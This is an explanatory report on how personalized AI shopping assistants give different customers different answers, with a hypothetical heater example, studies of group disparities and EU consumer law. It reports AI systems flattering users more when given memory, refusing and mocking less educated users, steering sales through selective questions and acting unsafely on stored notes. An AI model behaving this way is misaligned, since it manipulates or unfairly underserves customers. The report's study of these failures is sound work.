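# Liability and accountability when personalized AI models behave differently for each customer

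## How can one AI model treat each customer differently?

Companies increasingly deal with customers through AI assistants, programs that use a large language model to reply to what people type. Many of these programs rely on personalization, which means they change their output according to what they know or infer about each user. This information is called the user profile, and it can include earlier chats, purchase history, location or a stated identity. Personalization often makes answers more useful, but it also lets a shop treat two customers differently without either of them noticing. If one of them is harmed, someone has to establish what caused the difference and which company is responsible.

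Suppose two customers, Anna and Ben, are looking at the same portable heater on a retailer's website. Anna asks the site's AI assistant, "Is this heater safe for a small bedroom?" Ben asks, "would this do for a small bedroom". Anna gets a price of $80, advice to buy the heater, and a warning to keep it away from bedding and switch it off overnight. Ben gets a price of $95 for the same heater, a suggestion to buy a larger model instead, and no warning.

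Anna and Ben are fictional, but assistants that draw on earlier chats with a customer are already in wide use. In an example from Amazon, a customer tells Alexa for Shopping only that a dishwasher is flashing an error code. The assistant has the dishwasher's make from an earlier chat about detergent on another device, so it gives advice for that make. It launched in the US in May 2026, and more than 300 million customers used its predecessor, Rufus, in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) predicted that there might one day be as many versions of ChatGPT as there are users.

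### What the model receives besides the question

In most cases Anna and Ben are using the same model, but it receives different text for each of them. Before the model replies, the software around it assembles this text, called the context, which can include the company's instructions, facts about the customer, earlier messages and, at the end, the new question. The customer sees only the part he or she typed.

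The wording of a question can be enough to change a model's answer. Anna used the word "safe" and Ben did not, so a model may warn only one of them, even if it has no information about either.

The retailer's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, also shape the model's answers. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes them as directives that override what the user types and that users mostly cannot see. These instructions can have several layers. *Position is Power* (2025) sets out a ranking in which the model developer's instructions come first, then those of the company using the model, then the user's. Few companies publish their system prompts, so *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) had to rely on 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors. It found mostly operational detail, with much less about values or refusals. Operational instructions can still matter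 a good deal. If the retailer's prompt told the model to keep answers short unless the customer raised safety, that rule would be the same for every customer and would fully explain Ben's missing warning.

Memory lets a model use a customer's earlier messages when it answers. Within one conversation, the software adds the earlier messages to each new question. Across conversations, it stores notes or summaries and supplies them later. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a system that updates such notes in the background, includes answers to the same shopping question with and without memory. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends a specific trigger. The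 example illustrates the mechanism, but OpenAI chose it to advertise the feature, so it is weak evidence of how much answers usually differ, which would have to be measured.

Customers do not write most of these notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested and donated. Only 4 percent of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways, but some missed requests would not reverse so large an imbalance. About half of the entries held psychological information, such as one person's fear of failure in career decisions. Users can partly check what the system has stored, but the sources displayed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it,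 according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

A retailer also has records that never came up in a chat. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains how an assistant can look up purchase histories or account details and add them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Amazon has said that its assistant would eventually use activity in Kindle, Prime Video and Audible as well as in the shop. If Ben has a record of buying the expensive version of everything, that may be why the assistant suggests the larger heater.

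An assistant may also respond to traits that the system inferred and nobody recorded. In what Sampson and Bogen call user modeling, other AI models summarize a person's behavior, sometimes as a long string of numbers, and the assistant uses that summary. Even the engineers may struggle to tell which characteristics the numbers capture. Ben's clipped phrasing might lead a system to treat him as a tradesman who needs no safety advice. Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, give the example of a system that assumes a user is poor because of the region they live in. Such inferences can be wrong, and some have no basis at all. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) deals with models that fabricate user traits. It recommends labeling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from evidence, or generated without evidence. These labels would be a great help to Ben if he ever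 had to find out why he got the answer he did.

### Changing the model, or going around it

The methods so far leave the model itself unchanged. A company can also train the model further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning, or train a small add-on, called an adapter, that the software switches in for a particular user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that adapters could work across millions of users and change a model's behavior more deeply than instructions can. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that training for individuals takes a lot of data about each person, can fit that person's quirks too closely, and costs more than the alternatives. Sampson and Bogen report that companies mostly fine-tune for groups of users or for whole fields of business.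 A personal adapter is therefore probably the least likely explanation of what happened to Ben. It would also be the hardest to examine, because no sentence in the context would account for the model's behavior.

A more ordinary possibility is that the company is running an experiment. Online businesses routinely split users at random between two versions of a page or prompt and compare sales, a method known as A/B testing. Ben may have been assigned to the group whose assistant gives shorter answers. If the software ties that assignment to his account, he will get shorter answers every time he comes back, and to an outsider this looks just like a judgment about him.

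The language model may play no part in setting the price. A separate program can calculate it, and another can rank the products, before the assistant puts the results into words. Google's Direct Offers pilot works roughly this way. Srinivasan (2026) explains in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* that retailers set up discounts in advance and Google's AI determines when to show one to a shopper who seems ready to buy. Two people could then see different deals on the same rug, although the retailer never set a price for either of them individually. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of ‘surveillance pricing’* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that Business Agent, the sales assistant Google offers to retailers, cannot change a retailer's prices based on individual user data. That denial doesn't cover other products or other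 ways a customer could get a different price. Product rankings can also depend on a customer's profile. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that details shoppers save in Amazon's "Tell us about you" feature affect their wider shopping on the site as well as the chat.

### Chance and updates

Two other causes can produce the same pair of answers without any personalization. The first is chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, repeating this until the reply is complete. The same person asking the same question twice can therefore get two different replies. If the assistant includes the bedroom warning in 80 percent of its replies, whoever asks, the probability that exactly one of two customers gets it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent, and the difference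 would look like unequal treatment even though there was none.

The second is an update. If Anna asked on Monday and Ben on Thursday, the model's developer may have replaced the model in between, or the retailer may have edited its prompt, perhaps without telling anyone. Such changes also make audit results out of date. Even announced changes do not reach everyone at once. OpenAI gave its new memory system first to subscribers on two paid plans in the United States, and its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 list features that depend on the customer's plan. Two people can therefore be using different versions at the same time.

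To distinguish the possibilities, let P<sub>v</sub>(y | q, u) be the probability that version v of the system gives answer y to question q from a customer with profile u. A version includes the model, the standing instructions and any pricing program.

- Under personalization, the probabilities change when u changes and q and v stay the same.
- Under chance, nothing changes except which y comes out of the lottery.
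- An update changes v over time, and a randomized experiment gives different customers a different v at the same time. If the company looks at u in order to choose v, that is personalization again.

Comparing one answer given to Anna with one given to Ben cannot show whether personalization changed how the model treats them. Personalization might raise the chance of a warning to 95 percent for Anna and lower it to 60 percent for Ben, but on most days both would still see one.

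A legal claim still has to separate these causes. If Ben complains that the retailer treated him worse because of who he is, the retailer can reply that he was unlucky, or that he asked after an update. That reply is weaker for some parts of his complaint than for others. Prices normally come from a database, not from the model's random choice of words, so chance is a poor explanation for the extra $15. An experiment or dynamic pricing, in which a price moves with supply, demand or time, is a better one. Bad luck may be a defense to the charge of unequal treatment, but it is not obviously a defense to the charge that nobody warned Ben when he bought a heater for his bedroom.

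### Tailoring for the customer and tailoring for the seller

Customers request some tailoring themselves, as when a user tells an assistant to remember a nut allergy. Sampson and Bogen distinguish this user-initiated personalization from the platform-initiated kind, which a company carries out on its own initiative and often out of the user's view. The distinction is useful, although it doesn't show who benefits. Platform-initiated personalization can also help the customer. Amazon's assistant noted the make of the dishwasher without being asked, and the owner was presumably glad.

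Berrick and Gray think developers add personalization mainly because users want it, but they note that companies also know it can lengthen sessions and turn more visitors into buyers. In a letter to Google about its shopping partnerships, Senator Elizabeth Warren drew attention to the company's plans for "personalized recommendations and upsells"; an upsell is an attempt to get the customer to buy something more expensive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) explains that an assistant suits this purpose because shoppers can scroll past an advertisement or block it, whereas a sales pitch inside a conversation can pass for impartial advice.

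The pitch need not contain anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that favors a product only through the questions it asks. In the heater example, the assistant would ask Ben how quickly he wants the room to warm up, which favors the larger model, and never ask about noise or running costs. Ben would answer truthfully, and the recommendation would follow from his answers. The test used simulated shoppers, so it shows that this kind of steering is possible, but not that any retailer uses it.

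As one remedy, *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should stay on the buyer's side, and that a merchant who wants a salesman should run a separate, openly commercial agent. Ben would then know that the agent was working for the merchant, but he still would not know that Anna had paid $80.

### Who answers for the difference

An assistant usually involves at least two companies. The provider develops a model or AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it with its own customers. In the heater example, a technology company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The roles are divided the same way for Google's Business Agent. According to Srinivasan, Google builds the agent, and retailers activate it, customize it and will later be able to train it on their own data. Amazon builds its shopping assistant and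 runs it in its own store, so it is both provider and deployer.

The split matters because each company controls separate causes of the difference. The provider trained the model and knows when the model changed. The retailer wrote the system prompt, holds Ben's purchase history and chose the pricing program. Each may be unable to fully explain the answer on its own, and each has some reason to suspect that the other's part caused the difference.

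Liability means having to pay for harm. If Ben's bedding catches fire, liability determines whether the provider, the retailer or the heater's manufacturer owes him compensation. Accountability is broader and means that a company has to explain what its system did, let somebody check it, and put it right. A company can meet one responsibility without the other. A retailer might pay Ben to settle his claim but never disclose why the warning was missing, which would leave the next customer no safer. Or it might owe him an explanation for the $95 even though nobody would call $15 an injury. In practice, liability often depends on accountability, because a customer who can't find out how a system produced an answer will struggle to show that it wronged him.

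Both were easier to arrange when everyone got the same product. Every heater of the same model comes with the same warning label, so an inspector can buy one and read it. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) points out that even older recommendation systems chose from a fixed set of results, which testers could list and compare. A personalized generative system, in Cha's account, has a family of behaviors that keeps changing as people use it. Yet audits commonly rely on offline evaluation, which tests the model one question at a time, with no memory or user history. Cha's position paper mainly addresses harms that users notice and report, but the difficulty applies just as much to harms they cannot see. An assistant may pass such a test by giving the bedroom warning every time, but the result would only show how it treats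 a customer with no history, and Ben has one.

Personalization also makes it harder to show that Ben got a worse deal, because someone must first know what the normal deal was. Anna's answer could be the baseline, but she may have had a loyalty discount, and the model may have warned her because of a note about a small child. Once every answer depends on a customer's profile, there may be no standard answer, and someone has to decide which customer to compare Ben with.

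## How much do answers vary with the user, and who loses?

Researchers can measure how much a system's answers depend on the user, even when there is no standard answer to compare them with. They ask a model the same question many times, changing only the information it gets about the user, and compare the results. A difference may be useful adaptation, as when a vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes. It may be arbitrary, so that some customers get worse answers than others for no good reason, but no group does worse overall. Or it may be a systematic disadvantage, where one kind of user regularly gets worse answers.

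Much of the evidence comes from simulated users, which are cheap and raise few privacy problems. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two of 31 papers on personalization from a 2025 language-technology conference included studies with real end users.

### One question from 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) used real accounts in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person pasted 13 set prompts into their own account and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, credit cards and places to buy a house. The other four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. The researchers also ran an offline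 evaluation, sending the same prompts directly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The real accounts produced more varied recommendations than the offline tests on all nine questions. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the offline answers and 35 percent of the answers from real accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 percent. User profiles were probably not the only cause of the difference, because a chat app adds its own system prompt and a direct call to the model usually does not.

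Hearing about Tesla less often harms nobody, but a wrong answer to a factual question might. On one multiple-choice science question, the real accounts received all four possible answers between them, including some that never appeared offline. The researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this result doesn't show how common such variation is.

Wang and colleagues used artificial users, or sock puppets, to estimate how much the user affects a model's score on a whole benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Some sock puppets had a stranger's chat history placed before each question, and others had an invented profile. Across 10 sock puppets and 514 questions, one model's score varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. With Gemini, every sock-puppet score was lower than every offline score.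 A company that picks a model by its published score may therefore get less accurate answers once it adds its customers' histories. The effect might be smaller with real customers, because the invented profiles tended to produce more varied answers to the recommendation questions than real people did.

Both models are now old, and half of the people who started the survey did not finish it, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The study measured only how much the answers varied, so finding out who got the worse ones takes a different kind of test.

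### Adaptation that people want

Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that infers a profile of a scientist from papers the scientist has chosen, then tailors its reports to that profile. In 90-minute interviews, 21 real users found 73 percent of its profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory. This is decent evidence that personalization can help, but these users could edit their profiles and switch off any suggestion, and a shop's customers often cannot.

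The same users found nine kinds of flaw that the automated tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated a person's expertise. AI judges asked to predict the users' ratings never did better than someone who always guessed the most common rating. Many of the figures below come from simulated users, AI judges or both, so they call for caution.

Models sometimes fail to adapt when doing so would help the user. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) tested how models choose a reply language for bilingual users. For two models, the proportion of replies in each language barely changed with whether users had limited, working or native command of their second language. A customer who struggles with English could be worse off if a model gives them safety instructions in English, as it does for everyone else.

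### The same complaint in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested how AI systems choose remedies for real complaints that US consumers had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Two AI models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles to sound like people of different ages, education, social status and places. Three AI systems then decided whether the complainant should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy, or money. The main test covered 1,000 complaints and 72,000 rewrites, and Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance.

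Complaints whose writers sounded older, better educated or higher in status got slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap in money awards was just under half a percentage point, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. Because the model awarded money in only 8.6 percent of cases, complaints in the high-school style won money about 5 percent less often than those in the college style. When Priest added an earlier batch of 2,000 complaints, the largest gap was between high and low social status, at 0.84 percentage points, or about 8 percent in relative terms.

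Individual decisions were much less stable than these averages suggest. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system. For 10 to 23 percent of complaints, at least one of the 36 styles got a different decision about money from the others.

Most of this variation seems to have been arbitrary. Priest traced its sources for one of the three systems, a model called Jev that gives a probability for each remedy:

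- Only about 1.6 percent of the variation among versions of a complaint consistently followed the kind of person it sounded like.
- Some 47 percent depended on which AI model had done the rewriting.
- Another 12 percent came from the order in which the prompt listed the remedies and from plain randomness.
- Most of the remaining 39 percent was probably down to the exact wording, although some group effect could be hidden in it.

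Changing the relevant facts, for instance by adding a documented bank error, moved the outcome at least 49 times as much as the largest gap between styles. But a customer who is denied a refund because of their phrasing loses as much money as one who is denied it for sounding poor.

Narrowing the gaps between groups may not make individual decisions more stable. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in a single plain style before the decision, GPT-4o-mini's education gap shrank by 94 percent and its status gap by 87 percent. But individual decisions stayed about as unstable as before, and two of Jev's gaps reversed direction.

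The complaints were real, but the 36 writers were invented, and their machine-made styles may exaggerate how people write. Some rewrites also changed the facts, with one AI auditor flagging material changes in 3.3 percent of them and another in 11.7 percent. Leaving out the flagged versions barely reduced the instability in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, so altered facts do not explain most of it.

### Which groups get worse answers?

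OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), an early attempt to measure group differences in a working chatbot, compared replies to the same request when the user's name suggested a different gender, race or ethnicity. To keep chats private, the researchers had another AI model look for patterns across millions of real requests. They found no difference in overall quality. The AI rater classed a difference as a harmful stereotype in about 0.1 percent of cases, and in around 1 percent in some areas with older models.

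OpenAI was testing its own product, but it drew on real use at a scale that outsiders could not match. The result for gender is firmer than the result for race, because the AI rater agreed with human raters more than 90 percent of the time on gender stereotypes and less often on racial ones. It may therefore have missed some racial stereotypes. The method became part of OpenAI's routine testing, and the company still listed a first-person fairness evaluation in its April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5.

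A name reveals little about a user, however, and fuller descriptions produced much larger differences. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested Claude Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 by placing a short user biography before each of about 1,800 multiple-choice questions. On the questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers. Claude Opus refused almost 11 percent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with under 4 percent without a biography. It was also less accurate for highly educated users from Iran, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference by country at that education level.

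Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. In one reply, Claude declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." The researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies may have been caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. The models they tested are also out of date. Still, memory features now supply descriptions of the user automatically, so the set-up is less artificial than it was in 2024.

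Language can put users at a disadvantage even when the system has no profile of them. Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, asked several models 54 school-level factual questions and got poorer answers in languages other than English. *Lost in Translation* (2026) studied prompts in English of varying fluency and found that the models' grammar remained good, but their replies tended to mirror the prompt's content, organization and vocabulary. Someone who asks clumsily for help with a complaint letter may therefore get a weaker letter, despite needing more help.

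An assistant that acts for its user might also rely on assumptions about what similar people prefer. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had AI agents play people of different races, genders and political views and choose between two reasonable actions. They collected 506 everyday scenarios in which the agents' choices differed by group. In 20 scenarios with a formal and an informal channel, such as an online portal and a text message, agents chose the formal one 40 percent of the time when playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 57 percent of the time when playing White, Black and Asian people.

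If a shopping agent acted on such assumptions, it might file a written claim for one customer and only send a text for another. The atlas cannot show how common this is, because Alexander and colleagues looked for disparities and generated new scenarios to replace those that showed little difference. Their agents also played invented people rather than serving real ones.

### Memory and flattery

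Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real chat histories to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, they had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

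Each model answered without any history, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile summarizing that history:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
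| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The result for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that memory need not have this effect. Part of the increase in the other models may come from the prompt, because the researchers told the models to personalize as well as giving them the memory profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction, which in a shop would come from the retailer, may have mattered more than the information about the user.

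Gender and political views made no significant difference to either form of sycophancy that the study measured. Similarly, *OP-Bench* (2026) found that turning memory on made replies to simulated users more deferential whatever the user's background. The added deference disadvantages returning customers in general, and a test for discrimination between groups would miss it.

The way a system condenses old chats into notes seems to be part of the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems across five models and found that the models were more sycophantic with these systems than when they received the earlier chats directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts the memories. According to *The Personalization Mirage*, that step can preserve a user's misconception and drop the context that clarified it. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models with memories that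 contained a user's strong false beliefs or claimed expertise, and the models repeated the errors when answering objective questions, even though the user didn't press the point. These cases were deliberately difficult, and a typical customer's history would contain fewer such memories.

### Facts about the user that the model made up

A system can also adapt its answers to traits it has only assumed the user has. *The Personalization Mirage* gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 simulated users and set the models six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims it made about users were stereotypes or inventions with no support in the three facts. An AI judge sorted the claims, and a human who checked 400 of them agreed with it 95 percent of the time on whether a claim had support.

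The rate was 27 percent for the gift but 58 percent when the user asked for a description of his or her own apartment, a request that encourages invention. The lower figure is probably the better guide to shopping. When researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer, with evidence, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences incorrect, so the models could evidently be accurate when the task required it.

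Users who fit a stereotype received more unsupported claims than users who defied one (45 percent versus 37 percent). This may be because models guess more about users who seem predictable, such as a nurse who does yoga.

A wrong guess about a user can do lasting damage if the system stores it. In a small pilot with two simulated users, some models accumulated more than 120 inferred traits over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The prompt had told the models to retain earlier traits, which made this buildup more likely. But a wrong entry that nobody removes can make later recommendations arbitrary, even if every later step works as intended.

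### Does the profile change how safe the answer is?

Whether a model refuses a request depends partly on who seems to be asking. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model's internal estimate of the user's intentions helped predict refusals. When researchers altered that estimate but left the request unchanged, the refusal rate changed. Altering unrelated traits did not have the same effect. Much of this adaptation is useful, but if the model's estimate of a customer's intentions is wrong, that customer may be refused help that others get.

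Demographic traits seem to matter less. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested models in 2,160 simulated mental-health crises. Replies to elderly users had 23.5 percent lower odds of improving the situation than replies to other adults, while replies to low-income users had 29 percent higher odds than replies to high-income users. Demographics accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the model, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis accounted for almost all the rest. If real crises follow the same pattern, a company's choice of model affects a vulnerable customer's safety more than the customer's profile does.

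An assistant's notes on its own past work may be more dangerous than its profile of the customer. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested AI agents that wrote notes after harmless interactions and later used them in new tasks. Every model acted unsafely more often with notes than without memory, and the rates with notes ranged from about 5 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding an ordinary user profile changed the rate by no more than five percentage points in the main comparisons. With Sonnet 4.6, notes that stated a standing rule led to unsafe actions about 80 percent of the time, with or without a profile.

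The study did not cover shopping advice, but the same mistake could explain Ben's missing warning. If he had once told the assistant to skip the safety warnings about a kettle, it might have recorded that he never wants safety warnings, and so left out the one about his bedroom heater.

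## When is a personalized answer misleading or manipulative in consumer law?

If Ben complains that he got no warning, the retailer may reply that its assistant warns 95 of every 100 customers. Whether that helps the retailer depends on how courts decide whether a message is unfair. The rules date from a time when most customers saw the same advertisement or label, so a court could ask how a typical person would react to it.

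In the EU, the main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers a business's dealings with consumers before, during and after a sale. It blacklists some practices, which are always unlawful. For any other practice, an authority usually has to show that the business did something wrong, such as stating a falsehood, leaving out important information, putting undue pressure on the customer or falling short of professional standards. The authority must also show that this was likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as buying, that they would not otherwise have taken, as Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains.

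The average consumer is an imaginary person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and careful. The directive has three versions of this person:

- If a practice is aimed at the public, the standard is the average consumer it reaches.
- If it is aimed at a particular group, such as students, the standard is the average member of that group.
- If it is likely to sway only an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the business could have foreseen this, the standard is the average member of the vulnerable group.

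The UK has kept an equivalent test since leaving the EU, and it is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

Suppose the assistant falsely told Ben that the smaller heater could not warm a small bedroom. A typical customer might well spend more as a result, so Ben has a good case. The missing warning is more difficult because many customers would read it, buy the same heater anyway and keep it away from the bed, so the omission may not have changed anyone's decision to buy. Consumer law may therefore help Ben more with the bad recommendation than with the missing warning, although the warning matters more to his safety.

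### How many customers have to be misled?

The average consumer is a standard for judging how a person would react to a message, however many people received it. A company is therefore not safe just because most of its answers are correct.

The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what the directive means, ruled in a 2015 case about the Hungarian cable company UPC that false information given to one customer can be a misleading practice. A customer had asked what period his last bill covered, and the company gave him the wrong date. He canceled his contract based on that date and then received a demand for more money. The Court ruled that it did not matter that the company had made an honest mistake, or that the customer could have found the right date himself.

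In the EU, a company cannot excuse a false answer by showing that most other users got a correct one. The error rate can still affect the penalty, because authorities consider the scale of an infringement. But even a popular assistant with a good record misleads many people. If it answers a million customers and 99 percent of them get a correct answer, 10,000 still get a wrong one.

The trader is responsible for this. A trader is a business dealing with consumers, or anyone acting in its name or on its behalf. In Ben's case, that is first of all the retailer, because it uses the assistant to sell its heaters. The provider may also be a trader if it acts on the retailer's behalf, or if it runs the assistant in its own shop, as Amazon does. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices a right to remedies such as compensation.

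### What does "average" mean for an audience of one?

The retailer has a better argument if the assistant told Ben nothing false. The retailer can say that a typical customer would have ignored the sales pitch, even if Ben did not.

In *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024, the Court considered how rational a typical customer is. When customers signed a loan contract with an Italian bank, it also gave them optional insurance contracts covering risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority found that many customers thought the two came as a package. It considered this an aggressive practice that exploited framing, the tendency of people's choices to depend on how the options are presented. It fined the bank €4.7 million, partly because people who ask for loans often need money quickly.

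The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked whether the average consumer should be assumed to have bounded rationality, meaning that people have limited time and attention and make predictable mistakes. The Court of Justice kept the existing standard but confirmed that it leaves room for such mistakes, since the average consumer is only *reasonably* observant. An authority must still establish that the practice would materially distort the average consumer's behavior in the specific situation, and showing that a bias exists is not enough. A practice that sways only people less careful than average remains lawful under this test.

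Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a very cautious change and consider the threshold rather high. They note that the Court did not respond to the Italian court's suggestion that modern marketing calls for greater protection.

Personalization makes the gap in this test more serious, because the more precisely a pitch fits one person's weakness, the easier it is for the company to show that it would not have worked on anyone else. Suppose the assistant learns from Ben's history that he buys almost anything when it tells him that stock is running low. It truthfully tells him so at the right moment, and he buys a heater he doesn't need. Most customers would have ignored the message, so it would not have changed the average consumer's decision.

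One way to close this gap is to judge the practice by its effect on the individual. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive supports this for highly personalized practices, which it says can even be judged from the perspective of the one person concerned. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and *Compass Banca* didn't test it because the bank had treated its customers alike.

Other scholars want to redefine vulnerability. On this view, which Hinrichs and De Hert describe, anyone can be vulnerable online, because sellers can present choices in ways that detect, worsen or even create people's weaknesses. In a May 2026 policy brief, Albert, Sax and Helberger trace this vulnerability to imbalances of power and information between companies and their users. A court using this standard of "digital vulnerability" would look mainly at what the retailer knew and controlled, and less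 at whether Ben was unusually gullible. That would help Ben, who would struggle to prove how a sales pitch influenced him.

Both proposals face serious objections. A single standard lets courts judge every case on the same terms, and a small shop cannot anticipate the weaknesses of everyone who visits its website. If the law counts everyone as vulnerable, it becomes harder to say who needs extra protection or where ordinary persuasion ends.

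The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank partly funded by companies, warns that rules based on broad ideas of vulnerability could conflict with data minimization, the principle that companies should collect no more personal data than they need. For example, a shop might have to investigate its customers' health to avoid exploiting those who are ill. This is a good reason not to make the shop gather new information, but a much weaker excuse for a company whose assistant has already inferred a customer's vulnerability and used it to make a sale.

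### What would the Digital Fairness Act change?

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a law to replace the directive. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) acknowledges that the present rules predate personalization and the data economy. The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council have not yet taken positions, so the directive still applies. Companies would have to comply 12 months after the new law enters into force.

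As a regulation, the Act would apply directly in every member state, unlike a directive, which each country has to write into its own law. It would carry over the existing tests and add a chapter with nearly twenty new obligations. Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of that chapter would automatically be unfair, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An authority would not also have to apply the general unfairness test to those practices.

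Article 5(3) would change the grounds in the vulnerability test from infirmity, age and credulity to disability, age, credulity, or any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement could count, for example.

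The gravity threshold may exclude many states that an assistant can detect. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. A shopper may be tired enough to be easier to persuade but not tired enough to have impaired judgment in the legal sense. Ben's weakness for low-stock messages would probably not qualify either.

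Article 10 would help him more. It would ban online interfaces designed or operated in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behavior. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive covers. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A blacklist would name ten manipulative designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and the Commission could add others. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, which supports the proposal, cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one manipulative design on 97 percent of the most popular websites and apps.

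It is less clear how Article 10 would apply to a conversation. A chat window is an interface, but the retailer did not design the sentence that persuaded Ben, because the model generated it on the spot. The word "operated" may be broad enough to cover this. A court might still want evidence that the assistant regularly manipulates people, which would make the retailer's figures on its other customers relevant again.

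Article 12 would restrict advertising based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at customers they knew with reasonable certainty to be minors, or base it on sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or religion. The ban would probably apply if the assistant worked out from Ben's chats that he had depression and used that to choose an advertisement, but probably not if it worked out only that he was lonely. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favored a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal does not include one.

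Article 12 would not oblige traders to process extra data to find out who is a minor. Article 13, on personalized pricing, takes the same approach. This partly answers the privacy objection, but it also gives companies a reason not to look closely at who their customers are.

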